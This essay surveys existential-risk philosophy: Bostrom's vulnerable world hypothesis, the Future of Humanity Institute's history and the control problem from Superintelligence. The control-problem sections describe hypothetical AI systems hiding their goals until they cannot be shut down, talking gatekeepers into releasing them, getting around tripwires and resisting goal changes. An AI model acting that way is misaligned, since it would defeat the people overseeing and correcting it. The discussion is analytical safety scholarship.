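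The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of this kind are inflated. They assume that humanity will get its whole billion years if it avoids the catastrophe in question, and this assumption makes a large difference. If every century instead carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, a humanity that avoids one catastrophe can expect to last about ten centuries, which amounts to 10¹⁰ lives. The same tiny cut in this century's risk is then worth about a hundred lives rather than a hundred million. The case for reducing risk today is therefore weaker if the future stays dangerous than if it becomes safe.

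Bostrom expects the danger to humanity to pass. He thinks it may be very low once humanity has developed nearly all the technology it can. Few dangerous inventions will be left to discover, space colonies will survive a disaster on any one planet, and superintelligent advisers will help people foresee dangers. The largest estimates of what is at stake depend on the assumption that the present danger is temporary.

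Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes is also suspect in itself. If future minds run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises from 10¹⁶ lives to 10⁵². With a number that large, anyone can claim that a far-fetched plan with a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of success is worth more than saving a billion people for certain. Nobody could check that claim, or even tell whether the plan would reduce the risk or increase it. Bostrom acknowledged that reasoning about extremely small probabilities raised unresolved problems.

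The case for reducing existential risk is more convincing when it does not depend on the number of future people. According to Bostrom, people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he warned that these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement. If the risk of extinction is anywhere near that high, a project that cut it by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected eight million of the eight billion people now alive. It is difficult, however, to show that a particular project would achieve this.

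Someone can accept the large numbers and still reject maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways to improve the long-term future have expected value comparable to that of reducing existential risk. Bostrom had allowed for some exceptions in his 2014 talk. For example, if some possible futures are far worse than extinction, it could be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make those futures less likely.

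### When each new argument reverses the last

Maxipok sets a goal but does not show which actions serve it. FHI's researchers therefore looked for what they called crucial considerations, meaning ideas or arguments that, if sound, would overturn a practical conclusion rather than adjust it. Bostrom compared finding one to a hiker with a map and compass discovering that the compass needle has come loose. The hiker had worked out how much water to carry and made small corrections to the route, but those corrections were based on a meaningless compass reading.

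A series of such discoveries can reverse a plan repeatedly. Bostrom took his main example from Drexler's work on nanotechnology, which would let people build things with atomic precision. He asked whether a responsible group should support more funding for the technology.

1. Yes, because it could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. No, because states or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
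3. Yes, because somebody will develop it anyway, and it is safer if responsible people do so first.
4. No, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
5. Yes, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way. A project that starts earlier has further to go, so it takes longer and leaves more time for preparation.
6. No, because it would be better to develop superintelligence first. Superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not remove the dangers of superintelligence.
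7. At least do not oppose the funding. A small group would hardly change the budget, and it would lose the goodwill of scientists whom it might otherwise persuade to add safeguards.

Bostrom saw no reason to think the seventh step was the last. He suspected that such reversals are most common when people try to do what is best for the whole future. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a successful career, so the main lessons are well known, but nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation through the invention of superintelligence.

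It is hard to justify acting on a conclusion that the next argument may reverse. Bostrom had no complete answer, but he suggested avoiding hasty, irreversible actions and changing plans less than a new argument seems to demand, since another will probably follow. He also suggested giving several moral theories a say in proportion to their probability of being true, as if each had sent delegates to a parliament. Above all, he wanted civilisation to become better at thinking about such questions, though he admitted that another consideration might count against even this.

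He also recommended more research to find the missing considerations, and gave this as the reason for his own work. This advice is reasonable when waiting does little harm, but less helpful if a dangerous technology is advancing in the meantime, because a group that waits has in effect chosen to let it advance. The nanotechnology example is also more tractable than it looks. Several steps depend on questions of fact, such as who is ahead and when people start to prepare, which evidence could settle without any new philosophy.

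Sandberg describes another FHI result that supports caution, the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each member judges separately whether the step is wise. Suppose ten laboratories have made the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, even if all ten are careful and well-meaning. The remedy is for each laboratory to defer to the group's judgement or, preferably, for them to set up an institution to coordinate the decision.

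In 2014, Bostrom tentatively favoured both sides of the early debate about AI. He wanted faster progress on controlling AI, which was MIRI's subject, and more international peace and cooperation. He could not tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom made a more general case for institutions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he circulated in 2018 and published in 2019. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than any particular care.

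Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded many physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess why. Before long any capable science student could have worked out the method, and a few hundred people with a grievance or a delusion could each have destroyed a city.

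The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are involved. People and states have a wide range of motives; many act largely from self-interest, and a few are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

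Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This falls well short of extinction, but he thinks it is bad enough to justify measures that people would otherwise refuse. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

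Besides technologies that would make mass destruction easy for individuals, Bostrom considers those that could give powerful states a reason to attack. During the Cold War, nuclear-armed submarines helped keep the peace because they could survive a surprise attack and strike back. If they had been easy to track, each side might have struck first out of fear that the other was about to. Harm could also come from many people who each contribute very little. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees.

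The remaining danger is an accident that nobody foresees. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute. In 1942 physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Bostrom thinks it lucky that the mistake was in the calculation of the bomb's energy rather than the one about the atmosphere. Better cooperation would help least with such accidents, since even a united world might go ahead with a technology it believed to be safe.

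The harm in these scenarios comes from what people want, what they fear and how badly they coordinate, and none of it depends on misaligned AI. The imaginary bombs explode when their makers want them to, and the power stations in the overheated world produce electricity as designed. A perfect method for giving machines good goals would therefore not remove the problem by itself.

A supporter of the technical-first view could answer that an aligned superintelligence would find defences, or help states to cooperate, against a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's argument about nanotechnology relies on a similar hope. But the answer works only if superintelligence arrives before the black ball and the people who control the superintelligence use it to protect everyone, and both conditions are matters of strategy.

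### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first is to restrict technology. He thinks stopping all development is unrealistic, and that a permanent stop would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would never reach its potential. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones could delay a catastrophe, but would not help for long if attack stayed easier than defence.

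The second is to change what people want. This could help when only a few states can cause a disaster, but it helps much less when almost anyone can. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people a disaster would require. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number required might lie anywhere within a range of six orders of magnitude, halving the supply of willing people changes the outcome in about 5 per cent of cases, or about 10 per cent if the range is three.

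Bostrom therefore concentrates on preventive policing within states and effective governance between them. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. In some cases it would have to be working before anyone invented the dangerous technology.

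Such a system could itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom had warned in 2013 that constant surveillance might make it impossible to overthrow a bad regime, and that people could use speculative risks to justify oppressive security services. By his own rule, the total risk is what matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a black ball this century, and surveillance would prevent the disaster in four cases out of five, removing four percentage points of risk. If surveillance also creates a 6 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, it increases the total risk.

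The 2019 paper does not make this comparison. Bostrom says little in it about the drawbacks of surveillance and world governance because he considers them well known, and he adds that this does not mean they are minor. His argument is therefore a reason to take such measures seriously, but not a reason to adopt them.

The objection is also weaker against narrower measures. To reduce the risk of engineered diseases, Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures would protect against only some black balls, but neither they nor an agreement between a few nuclear powers not to strike first would require anyone to watch the whole population. Much of the case for better institutions therefore holds even if the Panopticon is unacceptable.

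### FHI's work on AI and its closure

FHI chose its subjects using the kind of reasoning it recommended. By 2010 its members thought that AI and catastrophic risks would probably matter more in the coming years than human enhancement, which still greatly interested academics and the public. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference specifically on AI, where attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a presentation there.

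Armstrong and Dewey joined in 2011 and 2012. According to Sandberg, many people working on AI doubted that AI safety had any real science in it, so FHI's members began to publish at AI conferences, which helped make the subject credible. They studied how to keep a powerful system isolated, how to let people interrupt it safely and how it might learn values by observing human behaviour. Some also worked on having a person step in during training, so that a system would not have to try dangerous actions to learn about them.

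The institute's strategic work also grew. According to Sandberg, its Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre started in 2016, as did the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in which FHI also took part. He says these projects connected FHI closely with AI engineers and policymakers.

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and at its peak FHI had around 40 staff. But it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had little administrative capacity for hiring and froze recruitment and fundraising in 2020. A large part of the second grant remained unspent, so lack of money did not end FHI. One administrator jokingly defined "the Oxford" as the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number FHI needed to get one small grant into its account after the university had already approved it.

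Lead researchers left and FHI could not replace them. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there for many years, blames a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, but warns that his history is not unbiased. The governance group had already left to escape the same bureaucratic restrictions.

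## The control problem in Superintelligence

The middle chapters of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) are about what he called the control problem: how the makers of a superintelligence can ensure that it does what they intend. MIRI's researchers had worried about this for more than a decade. Bostrom gave it a structure by separating it from problems that people already know how to handle, listing the possible solutions, and asking how each might fail.

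### Two agency problems

Bostrom started from the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises when one person acts on behalf of another but has different interests and knows things the other does not. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher gives the example of hiring an agent to find a house. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent looked at or how hard the agent bargained, and the agent will not have to live there.

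An AI project has two principal-agent problems. The first is between the sponsor and the developers, who may cut corners or want the system to do something different. Institutions have long experience with this problem. Companies, for example, pay managers partly in shares and set up boards to oversee them. The second is between the project and the system it builds. The usual remedies assume an agent roughly as capable as its supervisors, but the system may become far more capable. Bostrom uses the term "control problem" only for this second problem.

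In *Superintelligence 13*, a 2014 online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, a political scientist complained that other readers kept writing "we", as if all developers would behave in similar, benign ways. Even within one country, rival security agencies keep secrets from each other, and some are less careful than others. Bostrom leaves most of this to his later chapters on competition and timing. In the chapters on control, he asks whether a well-intentioned project could succeed.

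Bostrom thinks a project must have its control methods in place before the system becomes superintelligent. After that, the system might have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The project also can't rely on watching the system's behavior, since the system may cooperate only until people can no longer switch it off. Bostrom calls the moment it stops cooperating a treacherous turn.

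### Limiting what a system can do

One family of methods, capability control, limits the harm a system can do without changing its goals. Bostrom considers confinement, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

Confinement restricts a system's contact with the world. In an extreme version, the system can only answer typed questions with yes or no. But somebody has to read the answers, and a superintelligence might persuade or trick that person into letting it out. There may also be channels that nobody has thought of, like the circuit tracks that Bird and Layzell's algorithm turned into a radio. Stricter confinement makes the system less useful, which gives sponsors a reason to relax it. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes Bostrom's view that people cannot expect to keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short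 time".

Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book, thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to cutting off a system's electricity, if necessary at the power station. Cutting the power would work if people noticed the danger while they could still act, but a system waiting for its chance to make a treacherous turn would try to hide the danger from them.

Incentive methods arrange a system's surroundings so that cooperation pays. In Bostrom's most precise example, a machine wants only to collect reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers. Its makers hold the tokens and will destroy them if it tries to seize them. The first token gives the machine 99 per cent of the maximum score it could ever reach, the second gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. Bostrom supposes that betraying its makers carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token, while cooperating carries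 a risk below 1 per cent. If losing a token also ends the supply, the two choices compare as follows:

- Betrayal is worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 of the maximum, even if success would bring every later token.
- Cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum, even if no later token ever arrives.

Cooperation is therefore the machine's better option, but only by a small margin. The scheme's weakness is that people have to run it. The machine might respond to the risk that its makers will fall ill, lose power or make a mistake by protecting its supply of tokens in ways that endanger everyone. Its makers might also reward it for results that only look good.

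Robin Hanson preferred to rely on social incentives. He argued that people trust their neighbours because they live under the same institutions, not because they are sure they share the same values, and that machines could live peacefully under institutions too. This is plausible as long as the machines are not powerful enough to ignore the institutions, but Bostrom worries about a machine that is powerful enough to do so.

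Stunting makes a system less capable, for example by running it on slow hardware or giving it data only about peptide chemistry. Too much stunting leaves its makers with ordinary software, but with too little, the system may overcome the handicap, perhaps by inferring far more from the chemistry data than they thought it contained.

Tripwires shut a project down when a test detects an attempt to escape, a sudden gain in ability or a suspicious change in how the system represents its goals. An advanced system might find a way around them. Developers might also lose patience with repeated shutdowns and undermine the tripwires.

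Bostrom thought these methods could be useful during development, especially in combination, but only temporarily. They become less reliable as the system becomes more capable, and many of them make it less useful. *Superintelligence 13* adds that while a careful project restricts its system, a careless one may build an unrestricted system and overtake it. Capability control then has much the same effect as slowing down research, giving people more time to look for a lasting solution. The same discussion allows that this may be too pessimistic, because a restricted system might be useful enough to help its makers reach a safer position. But Bostrom's view, as summarised in *Superintelligence 20* from the same reading group, is that people will eventually want to choose what the system is trying to do.

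### Choosing what a system wants

The other family of methods, motivation selection, aims to give the system goals that make it safe. If this works, greater ability is no longer a threat, because the system uses it as its makers intended.

The most obvious method is direct specification, which means writing the goals or rules into the system. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which begin by forbidding robots to harm people. Such rules can have unforeseen consequences, which are the subject of many of Asimov's stories.

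Domesticity gives a system modest ambitions, such as answering questions accurately while affecting the rest of the world as little as possible. "As little as possible" is hard to define, since every useful answer changes something. The machine in Bostrom's 2012 paper that went on counting its finished paperclips illustrates why a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour.

Augmentation starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives, such as a detailed computer copy of a human brain, and makes it more intelligent. But its motives might not survive the enhancement, just as a brain injury can change someone's character. The method is also available only to people who build AI from an existing mind.

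Indirect normativity gives the system a procedure for working out what it should value, so its makers do not have to write out the values themselves. This leaves much of the hardest thinking to the system, but a mistake in the procedure could corrupt every value it produces.

Bostrom asked which combination of control methods would suit a particular situation, rather than recommending one method for all cases. Confinement and domesticity might work well together, for example, because the system would have no easy way out and no motive to leave.

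### The value-loading problem

Motivation selection requires a way to make a machine pursue the goal its makers intend. Bostrom calls this the value-loading problem, and one of his examples shows why it is hard. If programmers give a superintelligence the goal of making people smile, it could paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they give up on smiles and ask it to make people happy, it could implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of everyone's brain.

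Bostrom calls such outcomes perverse instantiations. Each one satisfies the goal as the programmers stated it but violates their intentions. The programmers can reword the goal to rule out one bad outcome, but the machine will search for another way to satisfy the new wording. It is better at finding such ways than the programmers are at predicting them.

Bostrom imagined a programmer who has to express a goal such as happiness in something like an ordinary programming language. No such language has a term for happiness. A dictionary defines the word using other words, which also need definitions. The programmer would have to keep defining terms until every one referred to something a computer could calculate.

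While the system is too simple to have a concept of happiness, nobody can make happiness its goal by explaining what happiness is. By the time it can understand the explanation, it already has some other goal, and it will resist changing it for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot would resist being reprogrammed to play draughts.

One possible solution is to give the machine a fixed goal whose content it doesn't yet know. Bostrom compares this to people writing down what they value and sealing the paper in an envelope. The machine's goal is to achieve whatever they wrote. It can't read the paper, but it can learn about the people who wrote it. If it estimates a 70 per cent chance that they wrote "happiness" and a 30 per cent chance that they wrote "freedom", it has a reason to protect both while it finds out more. It can change its mind about what its goal requires without changing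 the goal, so it has no reason to resist learning.

Dewey had worked on this approach, known as value learning, before he joined FHI. Its main difficulty is that the values aren't written down anywhere, so somebody still has to define what the machine is trying to discover and what counts as evidence about it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Ten years before Bostrom's book, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a friendly AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and then act where those wishes agreed. The proposal became Bostrom's main example of indirect normativity.

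Yudkowsky explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred who had become that person would be horrified by it. This conclusion takes a longer chain of reasoning than the diamond case, and the longer the chain, the harder it would be to explain the result to the present Fred.

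The system would combine everyone's volitions, giving more weight to strong, clear preferences, so that one held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted it to take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, there might be an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it.

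He intended this as a starting point. The system would determine what arrangement people would want in its place, which might not include an AI. He argued that programmers have no special right to decide for everyone and may be wrong about morality in ways they cannot see. He cited racial segregation on American buses as an example of how recently moral views had changed. A machine that permanently enforced the opinions of its time would preserve mistakes like that one.

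People's wishes might conflict however much they learned. Some people want as many children as possible and others want untouched wilderness, and neither group is necessarily confused. Yudkowsky proposed that the system leave options open where wishes differ, and shut down safely if they were too chaotic to work out. A safe shutdown would be far better than a catastrophe, but it would leave people unprotected against the next project's AI.

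The result also depends on how the programmers define knowing more and becoming a better person. Ten years in a monastery and ten years in a philosophy department might each make someone wiser but lead them to different conclusions. Yudkowsky conceded that the programmers have to choose the initial definition, and that different satisfactory definitions might produce different final results. The programmers would then keep some of the influence he thought they had no right to.

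No one knew how to build such a system, either. Yudkowsky revised part of the proposal within two days of writing it, and said he might abandon the whole idea the following year. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, December 2014) called the proposal a candidate for a first-best solution but warned that such solutions might be very difficult to implement. Bostrom thought it worth looking for less ideal solutions that would be easier.

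### The argument step by step

Gregor Betz, a philosopher in Karlsruhe, drew a map of the book's central argument. In outline, Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs it like this:

1. There are several possible routes to superintelligence, and intelligent systems can help to improve intelligent systems, so there is a serious possibility that people will create one this century.
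2. It would be able to bring all the resources on Earth under its control, including people.
3. Its intelligence would not determine its final goals.
4. Whatever those goals were, it would probably want as many physical resources as possible.
5. It would therefore be likely to take control of everything, so existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.
6. People can control such a system by limiting its capabilities or by selecting its motives.
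7. Limiting its capabilities is unreliable, because it will probably see ways to influence the world that people do not.
8. People therefore need methods for designing its values.

In step 5, "default" refers to what may happen if nobody solves the control problem. Bostrom is not predicting that people will fail to solve it. The orthogonality thesis in step 3 is not enough to support this step, which also relies on step 4 and on Bostrom's claim, omitted from the map, that simple goals are easier to build into a machine than human values are.

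The map leaves out the treacherous turn, the possibility that a dangerous system will pass tests of its goals. The argument needs this premise because someone could otherwise accept the first five steps and propose testing each system until its goals turned out to be good.

Betz also describes motivation selection as the only control method with a chance of avoiding the catastrophe. This claim is stronger than Bostrom's advice to combine methods, although it fits Bostrom's view of what must work in the end. Betz notes that designing a machine's values involves moral assumptions as well as engineering. Step 8 is only the claim that people need such methods, which is no reason to think they will find them in time.

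### Agar's case for expecting a solution

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) accepted that nobody had solved the control problem but thought it rational to expect a solution. He compared the problem to improving the batteries in electric cars. The best electric car of 2015 could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Even if nobody could yet build one that travelled 600, engineers knew roughly where the solution would come from and could largely continue what they were doing. He contrasted this with travelling back in time to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus, which nobody has any idea how to do. Agar expected progress in AI to solve the control problem, so he thought delaying AI would also delay the solution.

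Agar's main reason was that the ability to act in the world comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expected the first machines with goals of their own to be clumsy, so people would notice their mistakes and correct them. If a cleaning robot started ramming people, its makers would fix the program. If a machine built to study the causes of cancer started trying to give people the disease, people would notice when it recommended tobacco and sunbeds.

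Agar compared this process to raising a child, with the advantage that programmers can rewrite a machine's code. He also expected many artificial agents to develop together and restrain any that turned hostile, as human communities restrain dangerous members.

Agar accused Bostrom of confusing two claims. The first is that people will probably be unable to stop a superintelligence that decides to exterminate humanity. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that decides to do so. Agar thought Bostrom had supported only the first claim, and that only the second would justify delay.

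The distinction is useful, but Bostrom's argument requires a machine whose goal, whatever it is, gives it a reason to take resources that people need, not one that wants to exterminate anyone. Agar himself quotes Yudkowsky's point that an AI might neither love nor hate people but have another use for their atoms.

The comparison with batteries is also less reassuring than it looks, because engineers can measure a car's range by driving it until it stops, but nobody has an equally direct test of whether a machine's goals are good. Correcting clumsy machines would teach developers a lot, but some corrections might remove the visible misbehaviour without changing the goal behind it.

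Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Agar that trial and error would probably work if people could keep trying. Adler writes in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they do not think alignment is impossible, and that they compare it to early flight, in which pioneers sometimes died but others learned from the failures. But they think a superintelligence may allow only one attempt. They disagree with Agar mostly about whether the failures of weak systems will teach people enough to get the first very powerful one right.

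Agar added that a small risk can be worth taking. A morning jog slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day, but the benefits usually justify it. This comparison assumes that the risk from AI is very small, which is the point in dispute. His main example of a benefit is a program that finds patterns in data about cancer, and he says that many of the benefits of AI will come from such work rather than from attempts to build conscious robots. People could therefore have many of those benefits while delaying the autonomous systems that worried Bostrom.

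### Superintelligence without a single agent

Agar expected AI to become more like a person, with goals and plans of its own. Drexler disagreed. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each carry out a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Developing new services would be another such task, so AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Together the services might do everything a superintelligent agent could, but there would be no single agent with a goal to protect.

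In 2014, a participant in *Superintelligence 13* noticed that Bostrom's book seemed to assume that smart things are agents. If that assumption is wrong, several steps of his argument are much weaker. A translation service might draw on far more knowledge than any human translator without having any goal that would lead it to acquire resources or stay switched on. People could also use one service to check another's work. They would still have to worry about misuse and accidents, but these are closer to problems that engineers and governments already know.

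In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a software tool that searches very widely for a solution may find one that works in a way nobody intended, and that this can be dangerous even if the tool has no goal of carrying it out. The search might also involve planning, and the tool might find that more computing power would help the search.

Drexler claimed that people could get most of the benefits of powerful agents without building them, not that they would never build them. Developers have since given language models software tools and long tasks to carry out on their own, so the possibility of safer services has not been enough to keep people from building agents. His proposal may still be good advice, but developers and their customers would have to choose to follow it.

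### What Bostrom took from MIRI

The book draws most on MIRI's work in its chapters on values. Its main example of indirect normativity came from Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser and Helm, also writing for MIRI, had suggested before the book appeared that the only lasting solution might be to give an AI the right goals before it improved itself beyond human control.

Bostrom differed from Yudkowsky and MIRI more in emphasis than in his view of the danger. In 2004 Yudkowsky had complained that arguing about what a friendly AI should value was like planning a victory party before winning the battle. Without a technical solution, he wrote, the designer's intentions would not affect the outcome. Bostrom gave a chapter to choosing the values. He also saw a use for imperfect and temporary methods, while MIRI concentrated on theories of reliable reasoning and formal definitions of corrigibility. A reader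 could therefore accept his account of the control problem without accepting that MIRI's mathematics was the best way to solve it.

### Systems trained on human text

Bostrom's programmer has to define happiness in code, but the people who build the most advanced AI now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models learn to use the word "happiness" much as people do. When asked how to make someone smile, a language model is far more likely to suggest telling a joke than paralyzing the person's facial muscles.

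This weakens Bostrom's argument about timing. A system can now have a good working understanding of human values well before it is superintelligent, while its developers can still retrain it. This also partly supports Agar, who expected people to educate machines gradually as their abilities grew. Like Watson, language models had broad knowledge before they could carry out long plans.

But a machine can understand a value without pursuing it, so perverse instantiation can occur even when the machine understands what its makers meant. Yudkowsky's 2013 worry that a capable machine could win approval by deceiving people still applies, because developers reward models for answers that people approve of. It applies even to a model that sounds human, since a system can learn to write like a person without having a person's motives.

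Adler, who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's case deserves serious attention, describes the central difficulty as getting a superintelligence to pursue people's goals rather than its own. This is still Bostrom's value-loading problem, although developers now approach it through training and no longer have to define every human value in code.

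## Strategy in Superintelligence: who leads, what comes first and what races do to safety

A project that had solved the value-loading problem would still need time and a reason to apply its solution. Much of the rest of *Superintelligence* is about whether it would have them. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom later divided the subject into the control problem and what he called the political problem, which is how to get the people or institutions empowered by advanced AI to use it for the common good. In the book, the chances of solving either problem depend on how quickly AI improves, how close rival projects are to each other, and which other technologies arrive first.

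### How fast a takeoff might be

Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or longer, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one days or less. His formula for its speed is

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of well-directed effort put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both increase tenfold, the rate of progress stays the same.

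At first, nearly all the effort comes from people. As the system gets better at AI research it contributes more, and after what Bostrom calls the crossover point it contributes most of the effort. Suppose the developers always supply 10 units of effort, the system supplies as many units as its level of intelligence, and recalcitrance stays at 10. At level 10 the system supplies half the effort and gains (10 + 10) ÷ 10 = 2 levels a year. At level 90 it supplies nine-tenths of the effort and gains 10 levels a year. But if recalcitrance always equals the total effort, the system gains one level a year throughout, and passing the crossover point doesn't speed it up.

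The formula doesn't predict which of these will happen, because nobody has a unit for intelligence or a way to measure recalcitrance in advance. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought people should take a fast or moderate one seriously. Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on the book, wrote in *Superintelligence 6* that his case for a faster takeoff was weak. Recalcitrance might be low if a better program could immediately use an existing stock of computing power or written knowledge. She thought developers had probably used up both stocks, and that each could give only one boost anyway. Rapid growth in hardware would help any software project, not just AI. That left Bostrom's case dependent on an enormous increase in effort.

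Grace seems to have been wrong about written knowledge. Developers have since gained a great deal by training language models on it, though over years rather than days.

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, collected other doubts in his review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). He reported that Grace had also found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology greatly speeds up its progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised the possibility that intelligence might reach a limit because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. This could explain why whales and elephants, which have larger brains than people, are not superintelligent. Computers might then become as clever as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but no cleverer. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had not settled the question but had shown that an intelligence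 explosion was worth studying.

### One leading project or many

The speed of a takeoff determines how much a lead matters. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its closest rival. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will have a superintelligence for months before the rival's takeoff begins. If it lasts ten years, six months is only a twentieth of that time, and the rival may catch up by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers or stealing its code. A fast takeoff therefore makes it much more likely that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, with which it could dominate the world.

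A project with that advantage could use it to establish a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom's definition covers more than dictatorship. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he says that a singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and that many different groups could live within it. Someone could therefore oppose a small group taking control of the future and still want a singleton.

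The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several powers have advanced AI and none can dominate the others. Agar hoped that many artificial agents would restrain any that turned hostile, but Bostrom thought this unreliable. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. AI systems built from the same code might all share a flaw. Systems can also interact in ways nobody expects, as simple trading programs did in the "Flash Crash" on American stock markets in 2010. Bostrom suggested that without a state strong enough to enforce the law on the machines, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to survive by allying with a strong power.

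A multipolar world could go badly even if every machine obeyed its owner. If software can do a worker's job, an owner has a reason to keep copying it until one more copy earns only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. If the software is also conscious, the result could be a vast population of digital minds working as hard as possible for bare subsistence. A country that passed laws to protect them might lose the business to another country, since software can move far more easily than people can.

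In the 2002 paper, Bostrom had described a slower version of this process. Suppose two equally rich groups differ only in that one spends part of its income on art and games, so its wealth grows by 9 per cent a year while the other's grows by 10. After 500 years, the second group is almost a hundred times as rich as the first. The first group becomes relatively unimportant if property rights are secure, and may disappear if they aren't. A tax on the second group could protect the first, but if only one society imposed the tax, it would fall behind the others.

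These are reasons to want worldwide coordination, but a singleton might still not be safer overall. Other powers in a multipolar world may be able to resist a bad government or a misaligned machine, while in a singleton there may be nobody left to do so. Which is better depends on how good the leading project's goals are and how well many separate powers could cooperate. Someone who knew how to align a machine would still not know either of these things.

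### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

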